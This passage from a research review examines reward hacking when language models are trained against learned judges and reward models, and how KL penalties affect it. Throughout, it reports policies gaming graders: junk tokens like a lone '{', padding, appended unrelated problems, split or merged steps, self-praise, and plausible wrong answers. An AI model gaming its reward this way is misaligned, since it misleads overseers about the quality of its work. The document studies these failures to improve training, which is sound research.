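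The gold judge is itself a language model, so its errors could affect these results. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared gpt-oss-120b with the majority vote of a panel of reference judges on medical and science questions. The two agreed on 92% of verdicts about ordinary responses. But when gpt-oss-120b served as the training judge, the panel rejected between 15% and 28% of the criteria that gpt-oss-120b newly marked as met during training. This suggests that gpt-oss-120b can be too generous when a model is trained against it, which is more reason to distrust a high gold score than a fall in the gold score like the one reported here.

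### Agreement on a test set does not identify a safe judge

Developers normally choose between judges by comparing them on a fixed set of graded responses. Liu and colleagues did this with 738 responses, measuring agreement with the gold judge by Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Fine-tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter judge from 41.7 to 87.8. A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before it grades reached 85.9.

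The larger judge does slightly better on these numbers, but policies trained on it lost gold score, while policies trained on the smaller one kept gaining it. The smaller judge wasn't safe either, because its policies earned their high gold scores with text that also deceived gpt-oss-120b. The agreement figures didn't predict either outcome. The test responses came from a pool of other language models, so they probably contained little of the kind of text a policy writes after a thousand steps of optimization against one judge.

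The same mismatch is clearer in mathematics. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a two-stage grader. A rule checked each answer, then a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier re-examined the answers the rule had rejected, because rules often reject correct answers written in an unusual form. With an off-the-shelf verifier, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's independent verdicts, and the best checkpoint averaged 57.3% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with the rule alone.

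The researchers then fine-tuned the verifier to make it more accurate. On the answers that the rule had rejected, its precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall (the share of correct answers that it accepted) rose from 0.49 to 0.62. After about 450 training iterations with this verifier, the reward rose sharply, and toward the end of the run accuracy as judged by GPT-4o fell steeply. Most of the answers that exploited the verifier were a single symbol such as "{" or long stretches of gibberish. The experiment shows that making a verifier more accurate can make it worse to train on, but it compares only verifiers and doesn't test the effect of the KL penalty.

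Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, compared the same two verifiers in GRPO runs with no KL penalty and the verifier's verdict as the only reward. They first planted short junk answers in the fine-tuning data of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy so it would sometimes produce them. On the policy's ordinary answers, the fine-tuned verifier was 97.9% accurate and the original 93.3%. But on hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate verifier in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three. This happened because the fine-tuned verifier accepted junk answers more often. It accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

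### KL-free runs that stayed clean

Training on a learned reward without a KL penalty does not always lead to hacking, at least within a short run. Lyu and colleagues trained three policies without planted junk against the most vulnerable of their main judges, and none exploited it within 300 steps. The untouched base policy produced almost no junk that could exploit the judge, with only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses matching any of the 14 junk patterns the researchers looked for.

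With the junk planted, the policy found an exploit in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems but in none of 12 runs on easy ones. On an easy problem, the judge accepts most of the group's responses, so an accepted exploit scores little above the average and GRPO barely reinforces it. On a hard problem, the exploit may be the only response in its group that the judge accepts, so GRPO reinforces it more strongly.

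The choice of judge also made a difference. xVerify, a small verifier trained to compare answers and output a verdict directly, accepted each planted string on at most 0.4% of problems. No policy trained against it found an exploit. The learned reward worked about as well as a rule-based one for this policy and these patterns.

This is not very reassuring for a general-purpose run, because 300 steps is short. Huang and colleagues saw their reward diverge only after about 450 iterations, and the runs by Liu and colleagues lasted up to 1,200. The detectors also covered only junk patterns that were already known. Every problem had a whole-number answer for the judge to compare with, unlike a request for advice or a short story.

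### One recipe with two graders

Liu and colleagues could not compare their judges with a verifiable reward, because their instructions had no checkable answers. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with numerical answers. Either a rule or a judge can supply the reward on these problems, and a rule can measure true accuracy in both cases.

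The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters using Dr. GRPO, drawing eight responses per problem and updating the policy once per batch. The clip has no effect with one update per batch, so neither the clip nor a penalty constrained the policy in the unregularized runs.

In the rule-based runs, a correct answer earned up to 2 points, and further terms rewarded the required format. The judge runs kept the same format terms but used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to grade correctness. The judge received the problem, the policy's reasoning and answer, and the correct solution. It wrote a one-sentence judgment and gave a score from 1 to 5, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 2.

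The test accuracies after training without any regularization were as follows:

| Policy | Before training | Rule-based reward | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0% | 52.1% ± 0.3 | 20.7% ± 3.8 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 37.5% | 72.9% | 1.9% |

The larger policy nearly doubled its accuracy when trained with the rule but lost almost all of it when trained with the judge, even though the judge was given the correct solution and only had to compare the policy's answers with it.

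The smaller policy still gained 18 points with the judge, from a starting point of 3.0%, but it gained 49 with the rule. Part of the gain with the judge probably came from learning the answer format, which a rule needs to find the answer.

Ackermann and colleagues recorded the time course for the smaller policy, and it looks like hacking. The judge's score climbed sharply, while accuracy on the test problems peaked early and then collapsed. By then the policy was writing excessive brackets and inventing HTML tags, which the judge wrongly rewarded. Noise in the judge's scores wouldn't explain the collapse, because the theory shows that noise alone slows learning but can't make the true reward fall. The final accuracy of 20.7% is lower than the best the policy reached during training, and a developer watching only the judge's score would have had no reason to stop at that peak.

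The table gives stronger evidence for the smaller policy than for the larger one. The smaller policy's figures are means over three random seeds with standard deviations, and the 31-point gap is far larger than the variation between seeds. The larger policy's figures are reported without a spread, so the drop to 1.9% shows that a collapse can happen but not how often it does. The 1.9% may also be too low, if stray tags kept the rule from finding some correct answers.

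The judge was also weak, with at most three times as many parameters as the policy. When Ackermann and colleagues trained the smaller policy with a newer 4-billion-parameter judge, still without regularization, it reached about 41%. That was roughly twice its unregularized result with the weaker judge, but still below the 52.1% it reached with the rule. With the weaker judge, the policy had reached about 41% only when training used gradient regularization, an alternative to the KL penalty.

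Much larger judges can also fail. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a training run that collapsed even though its judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had a reference answer for every question. The policy's KL divergence surged while its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening such as "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting them.

### A reward model on open-ended instructions

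Judges are only one kind of learned reward. Ackermann and colleagues also ran the unregularized recipe with reward models on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano labeled pairs of responses to train the reward models, and it later compared the finished policies' responses with reference responses. The share of comparisons that each policy won changed as follows:

| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | After an unregularized run |
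|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.6% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | 26.3% | 44.2% |

The two smaller policies gained almost nothing, while the largest improved by 18 points. No policy collapsed, but Ackermann and colleagues stopped each run early based on its win rate during training, which they monitored alongside the reward model's own score. The table therefore leaves out any later decline. It does show that a KL-free run on a reward model can bring a real improvement if it is stopped in time.

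### What changing the grader can and cannot show

In the GSM8K comparison, β stayed at zero and only the source of the correctness score changed, so the difference in outcome comes from the grader. Leaving out the KL penalty did no visible harm when a rule gave the reward, but it destroyed the larger model's accuracy when a small judge did. KL-free recipes have worked well in mathematics largely because of their rule-based rewards, and that success doesn't carry over to a general-purpose stage where a model does the grading.

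The comparison can't show that the missing penalty caused the damage, because the runs with both graders lacked one, as did all the main runs by Liu and colleagues. Perhaps a penalty would have kept the policies near responses that the judges could grade correctly, or perhaps the policies would have found the exploits anyway because they were close enough to the starting model or earned enough reward. Only runs with the same judge and different values of β can separate these possibilities, and both teams ran some.

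## Would a KL penalty have prevented the damage?

A KL penalty prevented most of the damage in the worst of these runs, but it did little in several others and went with lower quality in one. Ackermann and colleagues repeated their unregularized runs with a penalty. On GSM8K they set β to 0.05, a cautious value from their reward-model experiments that they did not tune further. On AlpacaFarm they searched for the best β at each model size. The results are test accuracies for GSM8K and win rates for AlpacaFarm:

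| Task and grader | Policy size (parameters) | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, LLM judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% ± 3.8 | 24.2% ± 1.7 |
| GSM8K, LLM judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| GSM8K, rule | 0.5 billion | 52.1% ± 0.3 | 44.2% ± 1.2 |
| GSM8K, rule | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% |
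| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% |

With the judge as the reward, the larger policy collapsed without the penalty but improved from 37.5% to 55.5% with it. It still finished 17 points below the run that combined the same penalty with a rule, so the judge's errors still reduced accuracy. The smaller policy gained little or nothing, because with three seeds per setting, chance alone could produce its 3.5-point advantage. The same policy and judge reached 41% with gradient regularization, so a score much higher than 24.2% was possible with this judge.

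With the rule as the reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller policy's score by 8 points, many times the variation between seeds, and the larger policy's by only half a point. The smaller policy started at 3.0% and had to change more to solve the problems, which is probably why a penalty that grows with change hurt it more.

The KL penalty's gains on AlpacaFarm are smaller than the recovery on GSM8K but harder to dismiss. Every run used early stopping, so the table compares good checkpoints with each other, and the penalty still added 4 to 9 points. Tuning explains some of this gain, because the researchers tried five values of β for the two smaller models and two for the largest, while a run without a penalty has no β to tune. The best of five equally good runs will look about 1.2 standard deviations better than a typical one by luck alone. But the researchers repeated the whole pipeline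 three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, including supervised fine-tuning, reward-model training and the search for β.

### Penalties that did not help

Gao and colleagues tested several penalty weights with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. Gold reward plotted against KL divergence followed the same curve at every weight, and a heavier penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on it. At a given divergence, penalized policies earned more proxy reward with no measurable increase in gold reward, so the gap between the two widened. The researchers therefore turned the penalty off in their other experiments.

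They warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's own limit on each update also indirectly slows the drift from the initial model. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they could not explain why.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar check on a newer system. They trained Llama-3.1-8B against their largest judge that scores without reasoning (14 billion parameters), with the KL weight β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The gold judge's scores showed similar reward hacking at every weight.

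According to the paper, policies in this sweep reached high scores from the training judge when the KL penalty weight was larger than 0.01. A heavier penalty should make such scores harder to reach, so "larger" may be a slip for "smaller". If it is, the two heaviest penalties held down the training score but still did not protect the gold score. If the wording is right, none of the heavier penalties restrained the policy much. Either way, no weight in the sweep worked.

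A third comparison favors leaving out the KL penalty. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) trained models to write research plans. The reward was a score on a ten-item rubric, minus 1 if the plan exceeded 750 words or broke the required format. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained for 200 steps with a 30-billion-parameter model as grader, and Claude Sonnet 4 then scored its plans on validation questions. The plans satisfied 12.0% of rubric items before training, 23.3% after training with a KL penalty and 29.7% after training without one.

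Goel and colleagues checked the plans for signs of hacking and found no noticeable ones. The plans from the KL-free run had more specific details and fewer unsupported claims. With the penalty, Claude's specificity ratings got clearly worse late in training.

The 6.4-point gap is large compared with the reported margins of 0.9. But those margins come from resampling the evaluation results, not from repeating the training, so another training run might give a different gap. The penalty was also very light (β = 0.001), so it seems unlikely to have held the policy back that much.

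In their main run, Goel and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter policy on rubrics for longer, again without a KL penalty, with a frozen copy of the policy as the judge. The judge's scores kept rising, but after about step 120 Claude's scores began to diverge from them. Later plans contained superfluous details, which may have inflated the judge's scores. Goel and colleagues used Claude's scores to choose the step-100 checkpoint for their final tests.

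Human experts preferred that checkpoint's plans to the initial model's in 70% of comparisons, but in only 36% on feasibility. The run therefore improved the model without a KL penalty, but only because a stronger judge outside the training loop showed when to stop.

### Does the penalty address the right problem?

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object to the penalty on principle. They argue that if the proxy reward is wrong, the penalty limits how far the policy can optimize it but doesn't correct it, and that the penalty suppresses useful changes as well as harmful ones. They would rather correct the reward signal itself.

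The earlier example with three responses supports them, because correcting the exploit's score raised gold reward much further than any choice of β could.

However, the original argument for the penalty is a good reply. Keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate gives it a better objective to optimize, as well as a smaller space to search. Wang and colleagues themselves point out that training changes which responses the reward model has to score. Unlike applying a penalty, correcting the reward also requires some idea of where it is wrong. Wang and colleagues' method has no KL penalty in its objective, but it uses KL divergence to decide how much to distrust the reward.

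*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) identifies a more specific limit of the KL penalty. Suppose a verifier gives 1 to every response it accepts, including some hacks, and 0 to the rest. The optimal policy under the penalty multiplies the reference probability of every accepted response by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$. This raises the total probability of accepted responses but leaves their relative proportions unchanged.

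Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer 30% of the time, an accepted hack 5% of the time and a rejected answer 65% of the time. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives the correct answer 68.5% of the time and the hack 11.4%. As β approaches zero, these figures approach 85.7% and 14.3%. The hack makes up one in seven of the reference model's accepted answers, and changing β doesn't change that share at the optimum.

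Actual training doesn't have to preserve this mix, and Li and colleagues studied how it changes in a model small enough that they could calculate every probability exactly. A transformer with about 102,000 parameters answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems, choosing each answer from 100 two-digit strings. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one planted wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model was right 44% of the time, and about 13% of its accepted answers were hacks.

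When each problem had its own planted answer, training without a KL penalty reduced the hacks to about 2.5% of accepted answers. Because all 64 problems share the same model parameters, learning to avoid a string on the 63 problems that rejected it also made it less likely on the one that accepted it. A KL penalty with β = 0.3 returned the share of hacks to its original level and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

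The results were different when all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, because no problem trained the model to avoid it. At the learning rate selected using the verifier's reward, hacks ended at about 16% of accepted answers, with large differences between seeds. At a learning rate three times as high, their share rose by 60 percentage points. Staying close to the base model's mix of honest and hacked answers would have been much better here. Li and colleagues conclude that a penalty helps only when that mix is better than the one training would reach.

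Many exploits of learned graders work across prompts. In the verifier experiments described earlier, a lone "{" passed on 63% of problems. If that is typical, general-purpose training is closer to the case where a penalty helps. This extrapolates from a tiny model with planted errors and a rule-based verifier. Li and colleagues did not test whether the result holds for language models.

The proportions also don't stay fixed when the judge gives graded scores. If an exploit scores 0.2 points higher than an honest answer, then at β = 0.05 the optimal policy multiplies the base model's ratio of exploit to honest-answer probability by $e^{4}$, or about 55. Even the optimal penalized policy can therefore hack far more than the base model did.

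### Why the same β can mean different penalties

The KL weights in these experiments are not comparable. In Goel and colleagues' comparison, a drift of 50 nats at β = 0.001 would subtract 0.05 reward units, or half the value of one rubric item. In Ackermann and colleagues' GSM8K runs, the same drift at β = 0.05 would subtract 2.5 units, more than the 2 given for a correct answer.

GRPO's normalization makes the difference larger. Standard GRPO divides the reward by the group's standard deviation but leaves the penalty unscaled. For any one prompt, this is equivalent to training on the original reward with a penalty weight of β times the standard deviation. Suppose β is 0.1. If half of a group scores 2 and half scores 8, the standard deviation is 3, so the effective weight is 0.3. If half scores 8.98 and half scores 8.99, the standard deviation is 0.005, so the effective weight is 0.0005.

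This may partly explain why the penalty failed for Liu and colleagues. Their policies approached the top of a scale from 0 to 9, where the scores in a group become nearly equal. The penalty would then have been weakest while the gold score was falling. Ackermann and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, so their penalty kept its weight relative to the reward. It may even have become too strong. On a summarization task, they got better results by lowering β in stages than by keeping it constant.

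Implementations also differ in the gradient they compute, and two runs with the same β can therefore push the policy in different directions. The exact gradient of the KL divergence at one position in a response is the average, over tokens sampled from the policy, of

$$-\log u \;\nabla \log \pi_\theta,$$

where $u$ is again the reference's probability for the token divided by the policy's. A recipe that subtracts $-\beta\log u$ from the reward, as PPO recipes usually do, gets this gradient on average. If a programmer instead adds $-\log u$ to the loss and differentiates it, the result is $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ alone. Its average over the policy's own samples is zero. That penalty adds noise but no systematic pull toward the reference model, even though the KL value in the training log is correct.

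GRPO implementations commonly put the estimator from *DeepSeekMath*, $u - \log u - 1$, in the loss. Its average value is the exact divergence, but its gradient is

$$(1-u)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta.$$

Averaged over the policy's own samples, the part with the 1 vanishes. In the other part, $u$ reweights those samples so that they count as samples from the reference model. This leaves the gradient of $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, the divergence with the two models in the opposite order. The two gradients nearly agree for small changes but not for large ones, because $-\log u$ is close to $1-u$ only when $u$ is close to 1.

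Suppose an exploit depends on a token to which the reference model gives a probability of 0.001, and count all other tokens as one alternative. The pull of the penalty on the log-odds of that token, per unit of β, is then as follows:

| Token's probability under the policy | Exact KL gradient | Estimator in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 0.50 |
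| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.99 |

While the exploit is spreading, the common implementation of the KL penalty pulls back two to four times more weakly than the exact penalty would. Once the exploit is dominant, the average pull is much stronger than the exact penalty's, but it is erratic. When the exploit token has a probability of 0.99, nearly all of the pull comes from the one sample in a hundred that doesn't contain the token, and about 92% of groups of eight responses would have no such sample at that position.

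DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model (2025) describes the same problem for tokens that have become much less likely under the policy than under the reference model. There $u$ grows without limit, and a few samples can dominate the update. DeepSeek's correction multiplies the estimator by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the old policy that generated it. Differentiating the product gives

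$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[(u-\log u-1)+(1-u)\big]\nabla\log\pi_\theta = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,(-\log u)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta,$$

which averages to the exact gradient. The ratio also corrects for the fact that the samples came from a slightly older policy. The correction matters even when the two policies are identical and the ratio equals 1, because the ratio still contributes to the gradient.

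Bias in the estimator doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Gao and colleagues put their penalty in the reward, where the problem doesn't arise, and still found no benefit at a given divergence. Ackermann and colleagues put theirs in the loss, using the standard estimate from the training library TRL, and the penalty still rescued their larger policy. The bias may have contributed to the poor results that Liu and colleagues and Goel and colleagues reported, but neither team compared estimators.

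### Early stopping and the kind of exploit

None of these experiments changed the possible causes one at a time, so any explanation of the conflict is partly inference. Gao and colleagues' explanation is that the penalty works like early stopping. In the earlier numerical example of their law, gold reward peaks at 1.48 and falls back to zero at 403 nats. If a penalty makes the policy settle at 100 nats, its final gold reward is about 1.39. The penalty would therefore help a developer who keeps the last checkpoint, raising gold reward from 0 to 1.39, but not one who could identify the best checkpoint, because the unpenalized run had already passed through 1.48.

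Several results fit this explanation. The GSM8K accuracies come from the end of training, and the smaller policy's unpenalized run had been more accurate earlier. Goel and colleagues compared their 4-billion-parameter policies after only 200 steps and saw no obvious hacking, so there may have been little for a penalty to prevent. AlpacaFarm fits less well, because the penalty helped there even though every run stopped early. Some of that gain may come from tuning, but only two values of β were tried, so luck probably does not explain all of the largest model's 8.6-point gain.

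A KL penalty would still be useful even if early stopping fully explained its benefit. Choosing the best checkpoint requires a measure of true quality, which researchers have in these experiments but developers often lack. A penalty can limit how far the policy drifts without that measure, although developers still have to choose β.

Differences in judge strength alone do not explain the results. Ackermann and colleagues' judge had 1.5 billion parameters and no special training, and the KL penalty clearly helped one of their two policies. Liu and colleagues' judge had 14 billion parameters and was trained on the gold judge's scores, but the penalty did not stop the hacking.

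The kind of exploit may matter more. A KL penalty lowers the reward for text that is improbable under the reference model, whether or not the text is bad. Suppose an exploit requires 30 tokens of junk, each with a probability of 0.01 under the reference model. Writing it every time adds about 138 nats of KL divergence, which lowers the reward by 6.9 units at β = 0.05. That exceeds the 5 units a response could earn in the GSM8K runs, including format rewards. The brackets and invented tags in those runs would probably have incurred a large penalty too.

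The KL penalty is much smaller for fluent text that a judge overrates. If the reference model produces such responses one time in a thousand, a policy can switch to them entirely with a KL divergence of 6.9 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.35 units. Even at β = 0.1, the heaviest weight Liu and colleagues tried, it is only 0.69 points on their scale of 0 to 9, before GRPO's normalization changes the effective weight.

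## Which weaknesses of judges and reward models do policies exploit?

Fluent exploits add little KL divergence, and the simplest is a longer answer. Responses in every group already vary in length, so the policy doesn't have to produce anything unusual first. If the grader scores longer responses even slightly higher, GRPO can reinforce length from the first step.

### Length and padding

Zeng, Huang and colleagues at Tencent (2025) saw this in a run without a KL penalty, described in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*. They trained Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on two kinds of task at once. About 304,000 mathematics and science problems had known answers, and a verifier scored responses to them +1 or −1. Another 36,000 prompts came from users' conversations with chatbots, and a 72-billion-parameter reward model scored those responses from −5 to 5.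 Each response had a passage of thinking followed by an answer.

On the conversational prompts, the smaller policy's answers grew rapidly while its thinking stayed about the same length. Zeng and colleagues responded with a two-part length penalty. The first part starts when the answer is 512 tokens longer than the thinking and reaches −1 when it is 2,048 tokens longer. The second depends only on the answer's length, starting at 1,024 tokens and reaching −1 at 4,096. The sum is multiplied by 2, so a very long answer with little thinking loses 4 points on a scale that spans 10.

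With the penalty, thinking and answers grew together, and the answers stayed shorter. The finished 8-billion-parameter model scored 61.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark that corrects win rates for length, while the standard instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 54.6% without thinking. Because of the correction, longer answers alone probably don't explain the advantage.

The length penalty alone did not prevent padding. When Zeng and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter base model only on conversational prompts, with the penalty on, both the thinking and the answers lengthened abruptly after about 50 steps. The researchers stopped the run near step 150. A policy can evade the first part of the penalty by padding its thinking, which offsets padding in the answer. In the mixed runs, about nine in ten prompts had a checkable answer, so padding affected the training signal much less.

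Suppressing one kind of padding can also lead to another. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to continue conversations between people, using a 3-billion-parameter judge. The models wrote implausibly long turns, reaffirmed details for no reason, asked needless questions and repeated recent turns verbatim. Some used parentheses to offer several possible replies at once, presumably so that one would score well. Better filtering stopped the simpler tricks, but a reward based on length led to new ones. All of these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which no policy had trained against.

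### Tricks with structure

Other exploits depend on how a grader reads a response, or on how a formula turns its judgments into a reward. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained language models to check mathematical solutions without seeing the correct answer. They used these checkers to reward a 7-billion-parameter policy, with a small KL penalty (β = 0.001). The policy learned a different exploit under each of three reward formulas.

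- **The checker's final verdict:** The policy attempted the problem, then appended an unrelated problem that it could already solve. The checker graded the appended problem and gave full marks. With checkers that judged every step, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps. A checker that gave only a verdict lasted until about step 400. Accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero.
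- **A mix of the verdict (60%) and the share of steps marked correct (40%):** The policy split easy steps into many smaller ones. If one of five steps is wrong, splitting the four correct steps into 19 raises the correct share from 80% to 95% and the reward by 0.06, although the solution is no better. A problem that took the policy 19 steps early in training took it 39 steps later.
- **A reward for each step, divided by the number of steps:** The policy put its whole solution into a single step. One correct step then earned 1, whereas each of ten correct steps would have earned 0.1.

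The second and third formulas used the same checker but pushed the policy in opposite directions. Testing the checker's accuracy would not have revealed either problem.

Rahman and colleagues easily blocked the first exploit by giving no reward to a response unless it had exactly one answer in the required place and no text after it. With this rule, a policy trained on the best checker's verdicts averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained on the known answers. A learned reward can therefore work well once a program blocks the structural loophole. The KL penalty was very light, so the failures are weak evidence about what happens under heavier ones.

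### Plausible wrong answers

A program can't check in the same way whether an answer merely sounds right. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on grade-school mathematics with a reward based on the verdicts of a model judge that saw no reference answer. The setup suppressed the policies' reasoning, so they were often wrong. During training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%.

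The policies learned to make errors that look correct. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted such errors, and a strict ensemble of three families accepted 55% of them. A filter for length or strange formatting would probably miss them, and comparing the training judge with a second judge would reveal only some of them.

### How often a policy meets an exploit

Lyu and colleagues estimate a policy's exposure to an exploit, meaning the number of rewarded examples it will meet in training. They multiply the number of sampled responses by the share that contain the exploit and the share of those that the judge accepts. In their setup, a junk pattern that appears in 4% of responses and that the judge accepts 10% of the time earns about one reward per training step. That is about 300 rewarded responses over 300 steps, the scale at which a policy had exploited a deliberately weakened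 judge. They did not train against one judge because exposure would have stayed below 0.17 rewarded responses per step.

This estimate explains why a rare exploit can remain harmless for hundreds of steps even if the judge would always reward it. It isn't a general threshold, because the same exploit gets more reinforcement on hard problems than on easy ones.

### A judge with a known bias

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has found, or when. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which they add a single bias themselves. The proxy reward is

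$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b.$$

Here $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is an ordinary judge's rubric score between 0 and 1. A second judge looks only for one feature and sets $b$ to 1 if it finds that feature and 0 otherwise. The bonus α is 0.5 in the main runs. Training uses only the sum, but the researchers record both parts to see how much of a rising reward comes from the bias.

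The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO, and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers tested four biases: toward particular words, toward a warm closing phrase, toward praise of the response itself, and toward a fixed three-part layout. They tested each on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions.

Wang and colleagues date the onset of hacking using two measurements, each averaged over five steps. The first is the average gap between the biased and unbiased scores. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of responses earn the bonus. The second is the share of responses with the feature among those that score at least 0.99 on the biased scale. The onset is the first step at which both measurements reach their thresholds. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they try 12 combinations, with gaps from 0.08 to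 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%, and report the most common onset step.

The policy hacked the reward in six of the eight settings. The biased score kept climbing while the unbiased score stalled or fell.

| Task | Bias | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Onset (range over thresholds) | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 27.3 |
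| VerInstruct | Three-part layout | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 36.1 |

The benchmark for the VerInstruct runs is IFBench, a test of instruction following. The original model scored 31.7 and a policy trained without an added bias scored 33.3. Every hacked policy scored below the original model. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8 and the policy trained without an added bias scored 47.4. Two of the hacked policies scored slightly above the original model, and the self-praising one scored well below it.

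Self-praise appeared last and did the most damage on both tasks. A developer who inspected either run at step 400 would not have seen it. A general benchmark might not have revealed it either. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of responses, the self-praising policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5, slightly above the original model's 10.3.

### What makes a bias easy to find

The odds ratio in the table measures whether a feature accompanies good answers early in training. It divides the odds of the feature among responses with an unbiased score above 0.5 by its odds among the rest. If 10% of the good responses contain self-praise and 17% of the others do, the ratio is about 0.54.

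On both tasks, exploitation began earlier when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers that contain it, so the feature is already common when the policy starts to exploit the bonus. A feature that appears mostly in poor answers is reinforced less, because those answers' lower unbiased scores offset part of the bonus.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only six runs, and additional tests by the same researchers weaken it. They repeated two of the settings, the layout bias on VerInstruct and the word bias on HealthBench, with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. At both bonus sizes, the word bias had the lower odds ratio but took hold much earlier, at step 133 compared with 316 and at step 70 compared with 262. The odds ratio therefore doesn't reliably predict how early a bias takes hold when the biases are on different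 tasks.

Policies are probably also less likely to exploit a bonus for responses they rarely write. The two settings without hacking were the warm closing on VerInstruct and the three-part layout on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy wrote such responses too rarely to discover the bonus in time, which fits the exposure estimate.

After onset, the speed of exploitation seems to depend on how easily the model can produce the feature. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the words, closings and self-praise in 95% to 100% of attempts, but the layout in only 66%. In most hacked runs, the feature's share rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset, but the layout's share took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. Only the layout was both hard to produce and slow to spread, so its other properties could explain the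 delay.

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation may partly explain why a larger bonus made so little difference to this speed.

CHERRL's bias is cruder than most real biases because a single feature earns half the range of the ordinary score, whatever else the response contains. The unbiased judge is also a language model with its own preferences, although in a small check its scores differed from those of two of the researchers by only 0.095 on average.

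The paper describes its training objective as KL-regularized but doesn't give a penalty weight in the main text or the appendix. Its results therefore aren't evidence that this kind of hacking persists under a meaningful KL penalty, or evidence about runs with β = 0.

### Errors about a kind of question

The exploits described so far come from graders that overrate something. A grader that wrongly rejects good answers can also distort a policy, even on questions that were never in training. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied this in 814 training runs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

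The models learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0 and an abstention 0.5. The judges had no reference answers, and at their normal settings they accepted so many wrong answers that the models rarely abstained. Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, the judges accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

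Of the 750 training questions, 17 were about the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but one strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it could name before, but only about 1% of present-day capitals. It could still name most of the former-state capitals, giving the right answer to 94% of the questions it had refused when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

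The judge assigned "Rome" a 96% probability of being the correct capital of the Roman Republic, but rejected it because the threshold at this setting was 98%.

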